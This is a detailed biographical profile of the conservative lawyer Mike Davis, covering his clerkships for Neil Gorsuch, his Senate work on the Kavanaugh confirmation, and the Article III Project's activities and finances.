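# Mike Davis: Gorsuch clerk, Senate nominations counsel and founder of the Article III Project

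## How did Mike Davis come to clerk for Neil Gorsuch twice?

Mike Davis (born 1977) is an American conservative lawyer and political activist. He clerked for Neil Gorsuch on a federal appeals court and again, a decade later, on the US Supreme Court. He then ran judicial nominations for Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and in 2019 he founded the Article III Project, a group that defends conservative judges. Since then he has become one of Donald Trump's most visible legal allies outside government. He has also campaigned against federal bans on state AI laws and worked as a paid adviser to companies with mergers before the Justice Department. Much of this goes back to his relationship with Gorsuch, which began in 2005 with some emails about a job.

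The group takes its name from Article III of the US Constitution, which deals with the federal courts. The president nominates Article III judges, the Senate confirms them, and they serve for life. Some sit in trial courts, some in regional courts of appeals (Gorsuch's was the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver), and nine on the Supreme Court. Judges hire lawyers as law clerks for a limited time, often a year, to research cases and help draft opinions. A Supreme Court clerkship is about the best credential a young American lawyer can get.

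The Federalist Society is a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that officially takes no position on legal or policy questions. Its leading figures nonetheless set out to change who became judges, and the journalist Peter Baker told PBS that they built a pool of future judges for Republican presidents to choose from. Leonard Leo, its best-known leader, advised successive Republican presidents on those choices, and Trump relied on him heavily in his first term. Davis worked alongside this network for years before he drifted away from it.

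### Student politics in Iowa

Davis grew up in Des Moines and earned a BA in 2000 and a law degree in 2004, both at the University of Iowa. The dates come from his biography on the Federalist Society's website, which generally prints what its speakers send in. The Article III Project's *Our History* has the same text word for word, so the two pages count as one source, Davis himself. A front-page notice in The Daily Iowan (2019), the university's student newspaper, put the law degree in 2008, which can't be right because by then he had already worked in the White House and finished a year with a federal judge. If anything, 2004 looks early, because he was still a second-year law student in September 2003.

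The fullest account of these years is a Washington Post profile from October 2024, which the ABA Journal also ran as *Mike Davis trolls the left online*. As an undergraduate, Davis interned for Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, leading up to the impeachment of President Bill Clinton in 1998. He then organized students for George W. Bush's 2000 campaign and built what the profile describes as the largest student group on a liberal campus. The campaign work helped him get jobs in the Bush White House before and after law school.

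In between, he first appeared in the national record by going after a Democratic presidential candidate. Wesley Clark, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in Kosovo, announced his run on September 17, 2003. Two days later he gave a lecture at Iowa's law school for $30,000 plus travel. Before the announcement, Davis had emailed the dean, N. William Hines, to ask what the university was paying. Hines replied that a private endowment was covering the cost and he did not have to disclose it. Davis went over Hines's head to the university's general counsel, who told him eight days after the first email that Hines would hand over the contract.

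Davis then filed a complaint, *Potential Federal Campaign Finance Law Violations by Presidential Candidate Wesley K. Clark* (Davis, 2003), with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. Two other law students, Jason Cole and Annette Stewart, also signed it. Their argument rested on advice the FEC gave in 1992, when Vanderbilt University wanted to pay David Duke, a white supremacist then running for president, to speak on campus. The FEC allowed the payment on the understanding that Duke would not campaign in the speech or hold rallies around it. The students wrote that Clark had attacked Bush's Iraq policy in his lecture and, that same morning, had asked about a hundred supporters in an Iowa City diner to help him get to the White House. They argued that the whole trip was therefore campaigning and that the fee was an illegal contribution. They asked for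 fines, repayment, and referrals to the Justice Department and the tax authorities.

They lost completely. In the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*, the agency's lawyers applied a 1995 rule, newer than the Duke advice. It allows a public university to host a candidate if it makes reasonable efforts to keep the event academic and does not urge the candidate's election or favor one candidate over another. The test therefore depended mostly on what the host did. The university had canceled the press conference and banned signs, and Hines had screened the audience's questions for anything about the campaign. The university was not involved in the diner stop, and the rule did not limit what a candidate did before or after a campus visit. The commissioners voted 5–0 that there was no reason to believe anyone had broken the law, according to the FEC's case page, *MUR #5392*. The agency's letter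 to Davis, *MUR 5392* (2004), dates the decision to May 6, 2004.

The complaint wasn't frivolous, though. Time reported in October 2003 that the law on paid speeches by candidates was not clear-cut, and the FEC's lawyers noted that the 1995 rule had apparently never come up in an earlier case or advisory opinion.

Clark's promise to return his speaking fees seems to have owed more to a Washington Post story than to the students' complaint. The Post profile credits the complaint with drawing unflattering coverage for a new candidate and treats it as an early case of Davis damaging an opponent, which looks generous given the dates. Television stations in Little Rock and Iowa did pick up the students' questions around the day of the lecture, but the national story broke on October 8, when the Post reported on Clark's paid speeches, particularly one at DePauw University in Indiana. Late that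 day, Clark's campaign promised to give the money back, according to CBS News' *Clark Returns Speech Cash*, and the FEC said at that point that nobody had asked it to look into the matter. The students had sent in a first version of the complaint on October 8, but it lacked the required sworn statement, and they had to file again two weeks later. Davis was still early to the issue and had pursued it harder than most.

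### The emails of 2005

By March 2005 Davis was associate political director in the White House Office of Political Affairs, which manages a president's relations with his party and its supporters. Gorsuch was then a partner in a Washington law firm and wanted a job in the administration. In *Ohio*, an email to the White House aide Matt Schlapp two weeks after the 2004 election, Gorsuch (2004) described his volunteer work for Bush in Ohio and listed posts he thought he could fill, from the Justice Department's antitrust division to the office of the US Trade Representative.

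According to the Post profile, Davis helped Gorsuch get a senior Justice Department job in 2005. Some later summaries of Davis's life reverse this and have Gorsuch helping Davis into the department in 2006. The emails support the Post's account of the 2005 job. On March 9, Gorsuch wrote to Ken Mehlman, his law school roommate and by then chairman of the Republican National Committee. Gorsuch had interviewed the week before to be principal deputy to the associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, and he asked Mehlman to put in a good word. Mehlman forwarded the request to Sara Taylor at the White House and called Gorsuch "a true loyalist." Taylor sent it on to Davis that evening with a one-line request for help.

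On April 11 Davis wrote to Mehlman that the administration was making Gorsuch an offer. He credited two other people, Julie Myers in the White House personnel office and Jan Williams at the Justice Department. Myers's office had been checking Gorsuch's references at the end of March, and had even asked his assistant what he was like to work for.

Davis did help Gorsuch in 2005, so the reverse story is wrong about that year, but Davis's part was modest. Gorsuch had found the opening himself and felt that he and his future boss had hit it off. Mehlman pushed for Gorsuch, and Davis was the staff member who ended up with the file.

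Davis worked at the Justice Department in 2006, reportedly for about seven months as a special assistant US attorney (a temporary federal prosecutor or government litigator). Gorsuch was a senior official there by then and could have recommended him, which would have been a natural way to return the favor. The accounts that say Gorsuch helped Davis cite the Post profile, but it doesn't mention such help. They may rest on a misreading of its sentence that Davis "helped him [Gorsuch] obtain" the job.

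The friendship dates from May 24, 2005, when Gorsuch emailed his contacts about the new post. Davis replied within minutes. Gorsuch thanked him "for everything" and proposed lunch, and they settled on June 6.

On January 31, 2006, Davis emailed two versions of Gorsuch's résumé, one political and one not, to a White House lawyer who was looking at candidates for the Tenth Circuit (Davis 2006, *Neil Gorsuch*). Here too, others had recommended Gorsuch before Davis wrote. DocumentCloud's *Anschutz recommends Gorsuch* shows that a lawyer for Philip Anschutz, a Colorado billionaire and Republican donor whom Gorsuch had once represented, proposed Gorsuch to the White House counsel on January 12. The counsel's office replied on January 20, and Gorsuch had his interview on February 2. Davis's email followed up a conversation that a colleague had already had, and passing on such paperwork was his job.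 Bush gave his approval in March, and later in 2006 the new judge took Davis on as a clerk.

### Denver and the Supreme Court

Davis's first clerkship ended in 2007. He stayed in Denver and practiced civil litigation for nearly ten years, first as an associate at Greenberg Traurig, one of the world's largest law firms, and from 2010 at Wheeler Trigg O'Donnell, a Colorado firm. He opened his own practice in 2012.

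Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and Senate Republicans kept his seat open through the presidential election. To reassure conservatives, Trump published a list of people he might appoint, but Gorsuch wasn't on it. Davis told the Post that he then "harassed every person I knew in Washington and in Trumpworld" to get Gorsuch onto the next list, which did include him when it came out in September. It is impossible to say whether Davis's efforts made the difference. The only evidence that they did is his own word, and Gorsuch was a strong candidate without him. He had ten years on an appeals court, a Harvard law degree, an Oxford doctorate, and a reputation that already appealed to the people around Leo who were advising Trump.

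Davis's role after the nomination is better documented. Trump chose Gorsuch in January 2017, and Davis ran a public-relations campaign for his confirmation, leading the "outside support team," according to his own biography. CT Mirror (2017) reported that on March 16, four days before the hearings opened, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Bush library about the 2005 emails. In one of them, Davis had told Gorsuch to write to him at a private political address because he seldom checked his White House account. Blumenthal suggested that using such addresses might have broken the law on preserving presidential records. He added that a 2008 congressional investigation had counted Davis among at least 88 White House officials who routinely did official business through accounts on a Republican National Committee (RNC) server, and that the RNC had destroyed a large volume of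 those emails.

Nothing in the emails embarrassed Gorsuch, and the Senate confirmed him in April after Republicans abolished the 60-vote threshold for Supreme Court nominees. Blumenthal's complaint is still relevant to this history. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Nomination and Appointment of Neil M. Gorsuch* describes a release drawn from official records, and the 2005 messages to and from Davis's private account had government addresses among their recipients. Anything the two men sent each other only through private accounts could easily be missing.

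Davis then clerked for Gorsuch again, at age 39, for the justice's first four months on the court. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal news site Above the Law and a critic of Davis, writes that Davis likes to tell how he fired everyone at his own firm to take the job. Davis also often repeats a story that he says Justice Clarence Thomas told him over lunch during those months, and he later based a political strategy on it. When dogs on the Georgia farm where Thomas grew up killed chickens, the family hung the dead birds around the dogs' necks until the dogs lost their taste for chicken.

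Gorsuch himself took the usual route to a Supreme Court clerkship. He left Harvard Law School in 1991, immediately clerked for a federal appeals judge, and was clerking at the Supreme Court by 1993, aged 26. Davis went to a good state law school, waited ten years between his two clerkships, and reached the Supreme Court at an age when many former clerks are partners in law firms. Sheldon Kurtz, who taught him at Iowa, told the Post, "I never would have believed it." Kurtz said Davis was "not the crème de la crème," but was articulate and had "a big personality."

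Timing probably helped Davis, because Gorsuch joined the Supreme Court in April 2017 with cases to decide by the end of June, and a former clerk already knew how he worked. Gorsuch had plenty of former clerks to choose from, but few of them can have spent the previous year, as Davis had, campaigning to put him on the court. The job was short, and that summer Grassley hired Davis to handle nominations for the Judiciary Committee.

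## What did he do as the Senate's chief nominations counsel?

Davis joined Grassley's staff in July 2017 as chief counsel for nominations. The Judiciary Committee examines everyone the president picks for the federal courts, along with senior Justice Department officials, US attorneys and US marshals. The chief counsel is the chairman's lawyer for this work. He runs the team that checks the nominees, and he does much of the talking to their lawyers, their opponents and the press, but he doesn't choose the nominees or vote on them.

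### From nomination to vote

After the president names a nominee, the nominee fills in a long committee questionnaire about past jobs, cases, speeches, writings and finances. The FBI interviews people who know the nominee and sends its findings to the White House, which shares them with the committee. The chief counsel's team reads everything, looks for problems and questions the nominee about them privately. This work is routine for most trial judges, but the questionnaire response alone came to nearly 18,000 pages for Brett Kavanaugh, Trump's second Supreme Court nominee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2018).

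At the hearing, senators question the nominee under oath. The chief counsel helps the chairman choose the date and witnesses, and prepares material for senators in the chairman's party. Senators can send written questions afterwards. Kavanaugh received almost 1,300, more than all earlier Supreme Court nominees combined.

The committee then holds a markup, a meeting where members debate and vote on whether to send the nomination to the full Senate. The chief counsel needs to know beforehand how the majority's members plan to vote. After the markup, the majority leader, then Mitch McConnell, decides when the Senate takes up the nomination. The chief counsel works with the leader's staff and gives senators answers to the objections they are likely to hear. A simple majority is enough to confirm, and has been for lower-court judges since 2013.

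### The nominations record

Davis's biography on the Federalist Society website credits him with 30 hearings, 41 markups and the floor votes on 278 nominees by the time he left in January 2019. That is nearly one hearing or markup a week for a year and a half. More than two-thirds of the 278 must have been nominees for jobs other than Article III judgeships, mostly in the executive branch, because the Senate confirmed 85 Article III judges in all of 2017 and 2018, a few of them before Davis arrived. The Senate approves many nominees for such jobs without a recorded vote.

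The Senate confirmed unusually many judges to the appeals courts, whose rulings are final in most federal cases because the Supreme Court hears so few. By mid-August 2018 it had confirmed 24 of Trump's appeals court judges, already a record for a president's first two years, and by the end of the year it had confirmed 30. At least one of them, Amul Thapar, was confirmed before Davis took the job.

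Most of this would probably have happened with another competent lawyer in Davis's job. McConnell's Republicans had confirmed only two appeals court judges in Barack Obama's last two years, so Trump took office with more than a hundred vacancies across the federal courts. The White House counsel, Don McGahn, chose the nominees with Leonard Leo's help. In late 2017, Grassley decided that a home-state senator could no longer block an appeals court nominee by withholding a "blue slip," the form on which senators give their opinion of a nominee. That took away the Democrats' best remaining way to stop nominees. McConnell then gave judges priority on the Senate floor. Davis kept the files, hearings and markups moving fast enough for the others to use the opportunity they had created.

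Some Democrats had begun asking nominees whether the Supreme Court was right in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in public schools. Davis objected to the question, which several nominees declined to answer, including Wendy Vitter, a candidate for a trial court in Louisiana, in April 2018. People who hold that position usually argue that nominees shouldn't grade past rulings, because a nominee who endorses *Brown* will then face the same question about abortion. Critics replied that nobody is bringing cases to restore segregated schools, so endorsing *Brown* doesn't reveal how a nominee would rule in a future case, while refusing invites suspicion. Above the Law (2018) mocked Davis as the Senate lawyer who didn't want nominees asked about segregation. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, since Gorsuch praised *Brown* at his own hearing in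 2017, as Kavanaugh did in 2018, and both still avoided saying how they would rule on abortion.

### Kavanaugh's White House papers

Trump nominated Kavanaugh on July 9, 2018, to replace Anthony Kennedy, who had often cast the deciding vote. Kavanaugh had been an appeals court judge in Washington for twelve years. Before that he had worked in George W. Bush's White House, first in the counsel's office and then as staff secretary from 2003 to 2006, managing the papers going to and from the president.

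Grassley asked for Kavanaugh's records from the counsel's office but not from his years as staff secretary. Democrats wanted both. The National Archives turned down the Democrats' request for the staff secretary papers, which would have added more than 3 million pages, The Washington Times (2018) reported. Democrats also objected to William Burck, the lawyer screening the other records for Bush, because he had once been Kavanaugh's deputy. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, called this "an unbelievable conflict of interest."

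On August 15 Davis (2018) emailed out Grassley's full argument in the dispute, with the comment "This is the cure for insomnia." Grassley argued that a judge's opinions are the best guide to how he will rule, and quoted Schumer saying the same about Sonia Sotomayor in 2009. He noted that the Senate had not asked for Elena Kagan's internal papers from her time as solicitor general, the government's lawyer at the Supreme Court, even though she had never been a judge. He said the staff secretary's files were even more sensitive and mostly contained other people's advice. He also said that a lawyer close to Bill Clinton had screened Kagan's White House papers in the same way as Burck.

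The argument about Burck is fair, but the one about the files is weaker, because Kavanaugh had said publicly that his years as staff secretary were among the most useful preparation he had for being a judge. The fight continued into the September hearings, where Democratic senator Cory Booker released 12 pages of emails that the committee had marked confidential, according to Courthouse News (2018).

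The committee reviewed more than 500,000 pages, though Grassley had spoken in August of up to a million. He was still correct that no earlier nominee had produced as many executive branch records. House Democrats were also correct when they complained that senators had seen "only a small fraction" of Kavanaugh's White House record, as The Washington Times (2019) reported. Grassley decided what to request, and Davis supplied the arguments for that decision in the released email.

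### Christine Blasey Ford

On July 30, Christine Blasey Ford, a psychology professor in California, wrote to Dianne Feinstein, the committee's senior Democrat. She alleged that in the early 1980s, when she and Kavanaugh were in high school, he drunkenly pushed her into a bedroom, covered her mouth and tried to undress her. Ford had asked for confidentiality, and Feinstein did not tell the committee's other Democrats until September 12, after Kavanaugh had finished testifying. Ford identified herself in the Washington Post on September 16. Kavanaugh denied the allegation the next day in a sworn phone interview with committee staff.

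Davis questioned Kavanaugh and tweeted about it. At 11 p.m. on September 19 he posted: "Unfazed and determined. We will confirm Judge Kavanaugh." Two hours later he wrote that he had personally questioned Kavanaugh under threat of prison for lying, and that he was still waiting to hear from the accuser's lawyers, who he said were too busy with television to reply. Grassley had told reporters on September 19 that he was doing everything he could to make Ford, the accuser, comfortable. Davis deleted the posts in the morning and said he had meant Democrats' partisan attacks, according to Roll Call's *Judiciary Staffer’s Tweets Fuel Fight Over Kavanaugh Accuser* (2018). That explanation doesn't fit the second post very well.

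Davis was blunter in a later Washington Post profile, which the ABA Journal reprinted. He said that he didn't believe Ford and that what Kavanaugh did as a teenager shouldn't disqualify him anyway. He also said he would not have let Kavanaugh fail "even if the allegations were true." The committee's Republican staff described their interviews as objective and fair, which is hard to reconcile with the views of Davis, who had questioned Kavanaugh.

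Davis opposed a second hearing. When Democrats pressed to reopen the proceedings so that Ford could testify, he warned other staffers in an email that it would be "a recipe for disaster." The Post profile has the best account of the email, which later became public. Republican staff had contacted Ford's lawyers the day after she came forward and offered her a date to testify, according to emails reported in *Judiciary Committee Republicans have maintained open line of communication with Ford lawyers* (Rogin, 2018). Davis lost the argument, and Grassley scheduled a hearing for September 24, then moved it to September 27 at her lawyers' insistence.

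Davis handled much of the bargaining over the terms of Ford's testimony. The committee agreed to a smaller room and fewer cameras, and it kept Kavanaugh out while she spoke. Her lawyers also wanted only senators to ask questions and asked to call other witnesses, but Davis told them on September 23 that these points were "non-negotiable" (Kelkar, 2018, *Read emails about terms of testimony*). Grassley brought in Rachel Mitchell, a sex-crimes prosecutor from Arizona, to question Ford for the Republicans.

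Ford's testimony left several Republican senators wavering. Davis says he told Kavanaugh, as the judge went in to testify, "You better come out swinging." Kavanaugh gave a furious opening statement in which he called the allegations a political hit job. Davis is the only source for the exchange. He may have affected the statement's tone, but he can't have had much effect on the text, since Kavanaugh told the senators he had written it the day before.

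No witness to the alleged assault supported Ford, and the three other people she named as being at the gathering said they had no memory of it. But her husband and three friends gave declarations that between 2012 and 2017, before Trump nominated Kavanaugh, she had told them of an assault. The Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that there was no verifiable evidence for her account and that the people she had named "contradicted her." The second conclusion goes too far for at least one of them, Ford's friend Leland Keyser. Keyser said only that she couldn't remember such a party, and she told the press that she believed Ford, which the committee put in a footnote.

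At the markup the next day, the committee approved Kavanaugh 11–10, but Jeff Flake, a Republican from Arizona, said he wanted a short FBI inquiry before the final vote. The FBI reported on October 4, and the Republican staff said it had found nothing to substantiate the claims. Six years later, the Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse (2024), a Democrat on the committee, concluded that the Trump White House had restricted the inquiry and asked whether officials had "purposely curtailed" it, as The Intercept (2024) reported.

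Davis called Whitehouse's work "nonsense" in Fox News' *New report on Kavanaugh confirmation is a 'continuation of the Democrats' lawfare'* and said the committee had followed "the normal procedures." ("Lawfare" is his word for legal attacks he considers politically motivated.) He has a point, because the White House normally sets the limits of an FBI background check. But Whitehouse was complaining about that arrangement, since it let the White House decide how hard the FBI would look at the White House's own nominee.

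The Senate confirmed Kavanaugh on October 6 by 50 votes to 48. Michael Zona, then Grassley's communications director, told the Post that Davis "simply didn't sleep" and sent allies, reporters and other offices more updates than anyone could keep up with. Some of those messages survive in Justice Department files. In one from the night of October 2, Davis wrote, "The wheels have fallen off the clown car," and shared material attacking Julie Swetnick, a third accuser, whose story had shifted in a television interview.

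### Deborah Ramirez

Davis's conduct looks worst in the case of Deborah Ramirez, a Yale classmate of Kavanaugh's. On September 23, four days before the second hearing, the New Yorker published her allegation that Kavanaugh had exposed himself and thrust his penis in her face at a drunken dormitory party in the 1983–84 school year, when both were freshmen. Kavanaugh told the committee's staff, "That did not happen."

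The committee contacted Ramirez's lawyers within hours. It made seven requests for evidence between that Sunday and Tuesday evening, the last two twenty minutes apart. Her lawyers first wanted a call with both parties' staff to discuss how to proceed. Heather Sawyer, a lawyer for the Democrats, wrote to Davis on Tuesday evening that she had never known the committee to refuse even to speak with someone's counsel. She suspected that Republicans wanted to be able to "falsely claim" that Ramirez had refused to cooperate.

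Davis (2018) answered eleven minutes later, "I have not refused to speak with anyone." Before the committee moved to "the next steps," he wanted whatever evidence Ramirez had, and he said a letter or an email would do. He also asked whether she would testify to committee investigators. Her lawyers could have answered these reasonable questions.

The correspondence suggests that the committee did not treat everyone who made allegations about Kavanaugh the same way, although Davis wrote that it had used the same process for all of them. He had already negotiated with Ford's lawyers by phone and email. Grassley acknowledged in a September 23 letter that Ford had not yet given the committee any statement or other evidence, even though her hearing was already set for that Thursday. Davis received her documents at 9:18 p.m. on September 25, a little over an hour after he had told Sawyer that evidence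 had to come first.

The Republican staff's report, which Grassley's office sent to Senate Republicans on November 2, stated that Ramirez had "refused" all seven requests, much as Sawyer had predicted. The staff did speak to several of her and Kavanaugh's contemporaries. James Roche, Kavanaugh's freshman roommate, hadn't seen the incident, but he said in a public statement that Kavanaugh became aggressive when very drunk and that he couldn't imagine Ramirez making the story up. A friend who had lived with Ramirez after college thought her trustworthy but couldn't recall her mentioning the incident. The New York Times had found nobody who could corroborate the account and reported that Ramirez had told some classmates she wasn't certain the man was Kavanaugh.

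According to the Post profile, Davis circulated an email claiming that Ramirez had probably confused Kavanaugh with someone else. The claim came from a friend of Davis. The committee's report attributes it to a man who graduated from Yale in 1988 and whose name is blacked out. He told investigators that another member of Kavanaugh's fraternity had a reputation for exposing himself at parties and had lived in the same residential college as Ramirez. He also gave them a 1988 yearbook photograph of that student with his trousers down.

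The Guardian later discovered that the student was still in high school during the year of the alleged incident, and the Post confirmed it, so he could hardly have been the Yale student Ramirez remembered. The finding rules out the only alternative culprit in the report, though it doesn't show that her account was true. The committee's staff had reason to check. Someone who graduated in 1988 would normally have arrived at Yale in the fall of 1984, after the party Ramirez described, and a 1988 yearbook picture is weak evidence of who was on campus four years earlier.

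The committee nonetheless printed the claim next to its conclusion that there was "no verifiable evidence" for her allegation. Outlets such as Blaze Media gave the report the reception its writers must have hoped for, as in *Judiciary committee report clears Brett Kavanaugh of sexual assault allegations* (2018). Davis told the Post he could not explain how the claim got into the report. But he had circulated it himself, and his nominations staff had carried out the investigation with the committee's oversight staff.

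## What is the Article III Project, and how did Davis become a Trump ally?

Davis left the Senate in January 2019 and launched the Article III Project (A3P) that May. It is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt group that can lobby freely and doesn't have to name its donors publicly. In its launch release, the group promised to help confirm Trump's judges, defend them once they were on the bench, and fight "assaults on judicial independence," including plans to add seats to the courts, limit judges' terms or impeach them. Davis wanted to keep the group "lean and mean," with a few lawyers, researchers and press people.

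At that point he was still working with the conservative legal establishment. He looked forward to working "hand-in-glove" with the Judicial Crisis Network, which campaigned for Republican judicial nominees and had links to Leonard Leo. The network gave A3P more than $83,000, according to the Washington Post profile in the ABA Journal. A3P raised about $259,000 in 2019, so if the whole gift came that year, it made up almost a third of that total.

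### From Leo to Trump

Also in 2019, Davis told Federalist Society students in Iowa that Leo was a "longtime friend" and "the godfather of the conservative judicial movement." After the 2020 election, Trump's Justice Department appointees and judges around the country refused to help him overturn the result. Trump then turned on the lawyers who had helped him pick judges, and by early 2024 he was no longer speaking to Leo. Davis said on a podcast that year that he hadn't talked to Leo for a while either. The Post reported that Davis chuckled when the host called the Federalist Society "a dud."

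Davis's politics had been moving toward Trump's for longer than that. Wren (2024), in *Trump’s Chief Legal Defender Vows a ‘Reign of Terror’*, a Politico profile, reported that Davis voted for Trump in 2016 and began wearing a red MAGA cap around Denver. Davis told Wren that he used to be "much more globalist" on trade and immigration.

Davis became useful to Trump in August 2022, when the FBI searched Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, for classified documents. He went on television to defend Trump and kept doing so regularly. In Frontline's *Mike Davis*, an interview recorded in April 2025 for a PBS documentary, he described Trump after the search as "a dead political body left on the side of the road." He said he seemed to be the only person willing to defend Trump on Fox News every day.

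Davis's main legal argument was that the Presidential Records Act allowed Trump to keep the papers. The argument was weak because the act makes a president's official records public property. Aileen Cannon, the Trump appointee who heard the documents case, refused to dismiss it on that basis, though she later dismissed it because she found the prosecutor's appointment unlawful. But few other lawyers with Davis's credentials made Trump's case so often. Davis told Wren that Trump would remember "who ran to him and who ran from him."

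By 2024 Davis was promising to play a "key role" in choosing judges for a second Trump term. He told the Post that its judges should be "even more fearless" than those of the first term, and unafraid of "the blowback from the liberal media and the outside groups." Gregg Nunziata, who runs the Society for the Rule of Law, a conservative group critical of Trump, worried that this would mean "personal or political loyalty tests." Alex Aronson, of the progressive watchdog Court Accountability, predicted that Davis's choices would put loyalties and grudges ahead of the Constitution.

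Davis's definition of courage in judges leaves out ruling against the president who appointed them. He could fairly reply that every president wants judges who won't bend to his opponents. But Trump had complained that January that Republican judges "go out of their way to show they are totally impartial," which makes Nunziata's worry seem reasonable. In 2025 Trump nominated Emil Bove, one of his former criminal defense lawyers, to an appeals court. Davis backed Bove, and the Senate narrowly confirmed him.

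### Airtime, posts and phone calls

A3P is mostly a platform for Davis. Wren found that it had a staff of eight, some volunteers and no offices in 2024. Davis told the Post that he had made more than 4,200 media appearances in two years. That figure is his own, but the newspaper itself counted more than 22,000 posts and reposts by Davis on X from the start of 2024 to October, or 77 a day. Trump had shared Davis's posts nine times that year.

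Davis's steady output matters because some of it reaches Trump. In May 2024, outside the New York courtroom where he was on trial, Trump called Davis "highly respected" and read reporters a post in which Davis had described that day's proceedings as "blatant lawfare." This gave Trump an endorsement from a former Supreme Court clerk and Davis an audience that no advocacy group of his size could buy. The two men may also have been talking directly. On another day of the trial, Wren noticed that Davis left three times to take calls, and later found that all three matched breaks in court. Davis wouldn't say who had called.

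The group also pressures senators. Mark Lucas, its former executive vice president, built an online "action center" that helps volunteers contact their lawmakers. Article III Project's *A3P brings brass knuckles to fight leftist lawfare* credits the group with over 2 million such contacts in support of Gorsuch, Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, and with helping to confirm more than 230 Article III judges. These claims can't be right as they stand, because Gorsuch and Kavanaugh were on the Supreme Court before A3P existed, and Trump had already appointed 107 appeals and trial court judges by then, according to the group's launch release. Davis worked on many of those confirmations, but as a Senate employee or, in Gorsuch's case, as an outside campaigner.

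### The money

Davis runs A3P alongside a charitable arm, the Article III Foundation, and the Internet Accountability Project (IAP), which campaigns against large technology companies. He also started Unsilenced Majority, a small group opposed to "cancel culture." The tax returns of the three larger groups, which the website Siviq republishes, give this picture of what they raised:

| Year | A3P | Foundation | IAP |
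|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $259,106 | – | $90,000 |
| 2020 | $21,205 | $0 | $115,365 |
| 2021 | $4,366 | $0 | $275,410 |
| 2022 | – | $2,000 | $264,624 |
| 2023 | $136,322 | $269,620 | $111,062 |
| 2024 | $661,769 | $1,810,101 | $145,180 |

The Post reported that A3P and IAP together raised about $1 million from 2019 to 2022, and that nearly $700,000 of it went to Davis or his business, MRD Strategies. Most of the money came through IAP. After its first year, A3P raised very little until Trump's 2024 campaign was under way.

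Davis replied that the money had gone only to the business, which used it to pay "his team," and that he had spent more than $2.5 million of his own on A3P. "This isn't an enrichment endeavor," he said. "This is a passion project." His explanation conflicts with returns he signed. IAP's return for 2019 lists $66,000 in pay to Davis, all the group spent that year, and the next return lists $90,000 out of about $101,000 in spending. He told the Post he would file amended returns, and he also promised to fix A3P's registration in Virginia, where the group is based and had lacked permission to raise money since August 2022.

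The $2.5 million is hard to check. It is several times what A3P reported raising in those five years, so Davis must have spent most of it outside the group's accounts, or he may be counting the value of his own time.

In 2024, by contrast, the three groups raised more than $2.6 million, about five times as much as in 2023, spent less than half of it and reported paying Davis nothing. The returns don't show whether his businesses were paid, because most of the spending went to outside firms that the returns don't name. The foundation alone spent $236,000 on management, $262,400 on communications consulting and $222,598 on legal fees. It also reported paying no contractor more than $100,000. If so, it split those fees among at least eight contractors, and any share for Davis's companies was limited.

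Part of the new money came from Trump's leadership PAC, a political committee he controlled, which gave $150,000 in 2024, equal to nearly a quarter of what A3P raised that year. Grantable's *Article Iii Foundation*, a funding profile drawn from tax filings, traces about $418,000 in grants to the charitable arm over 2023 and 2024, including $300,000 from a foundation named after John F. Cuneo Jr. That leaves about four-fifths of the arm's income in those years unexplained.

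The returns also cast doubt on the claimed cost of one of the group's ad campaigns. Before the 2024 election, A3P ran ads in swing states warning undocumented immigrants that it is illegal for noncitizens to vote, and Wren put the cost at $1 million. But A3P and its foundation reported spending less than $94,000 on advertising for the whole year, and less than $450,000 even with all their communications consulting included. Either somebody else paid for much of the airtime or the campaign cost far less than Wren said.

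### "Reign of terror"

Many people first heard of Davis when he told the conservative podcast host Benny Johnson that he would like to be acting attorney general for three weeks and conduct a "reign of terror" before leaving town with a pardon from Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) and Politico date the appearance to September 2023, while Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, dates it to August. Davis said he had five lists of people: those he would fire, indict (including Joe Biden), deport, detain and pardon. He also said he would put "kids in cages" and hold people in a "D.C. gulag."

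That November the broadcaster Mehdi Hasan criticized the remarks, and Davis replied that he had already picked out Hasan's spot in the gulag. In the summer of 2024 he warned Jack Smith, the special counsel prosecuting Trump, that on Inauguration Day "you're going to become the hunted."

Davis says he is trolling, or making outrageous statements to provoke his opponents and get attention. He told Wren that he did not really want children in cages, and called the podcast clip "a self-inflicted wound." He said he wanted to show Democrats that a politicized justice system could one day be used against them too.

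Some evidence suggests that he was joking about journalists. At the Republican convention in July 2024, a woman in Donald Trump Jr.'s entourage told Wren to delete his notes, and several men blocked his way to the elevators. Davis confronted her and said this wasn't North Korea, according to Davis and a second person who heard his account soon afterwards. He then checked on Wren for days. He was less reassuring about immigrant children, and wouldn't answer when asked whether the first Trump administration had been wrong to separate families at the border.

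Davis was mostly serious about the other lists. He had exaggerated the details in 2023, but in an April 2025 interview with Frontline he argued in earnest for most of the program, covering firings, indictments, pardons and deportations. He said that prosecutors who had "persecuted" the January 6 rioters should lose their jobs, and he hoped that FBI agents who had gone after political enemies would face "much worse," including prosecution. He was "very happy" that Trump's pardons on his first day back were so broad, and when the interviewer asked about violent offenders, he changed the subject to left-wing rioters. He also defended the flights that took Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador without hearings.

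Davis justifies retribution as a part of justice that restores victims and deters the next offender. That argument works only if the targets did something wrong. His main example is that prosecutors charged January 6 rioters under an obstruction law written after the Enron accounting scandal. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2024, so he was right that they had stretched it. But nearly all the trial judges in Washington who considered the question had accepted the prosecutors' reading. Losing a legal argument that most judges found convincing isn't usually grounds for firing a prosecutor, let alone charging one.

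He made the same argument about Trump's executive orders against law firms that had worked for Trump's opponents. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances and their clients' government contracts. "It's retribution," Davis said, and "two wrongs don't make it right, but it makes it even." The interviewer asked about people with valid claims against the government whose lawyers might now be afraid to take their cases. Davis said he hoped the lawyers would be afraid, and that such clients should hire somebody else. Several large firms made deals with Trump. Four others sued, and federal judges struck down the orders against all four in 2025.

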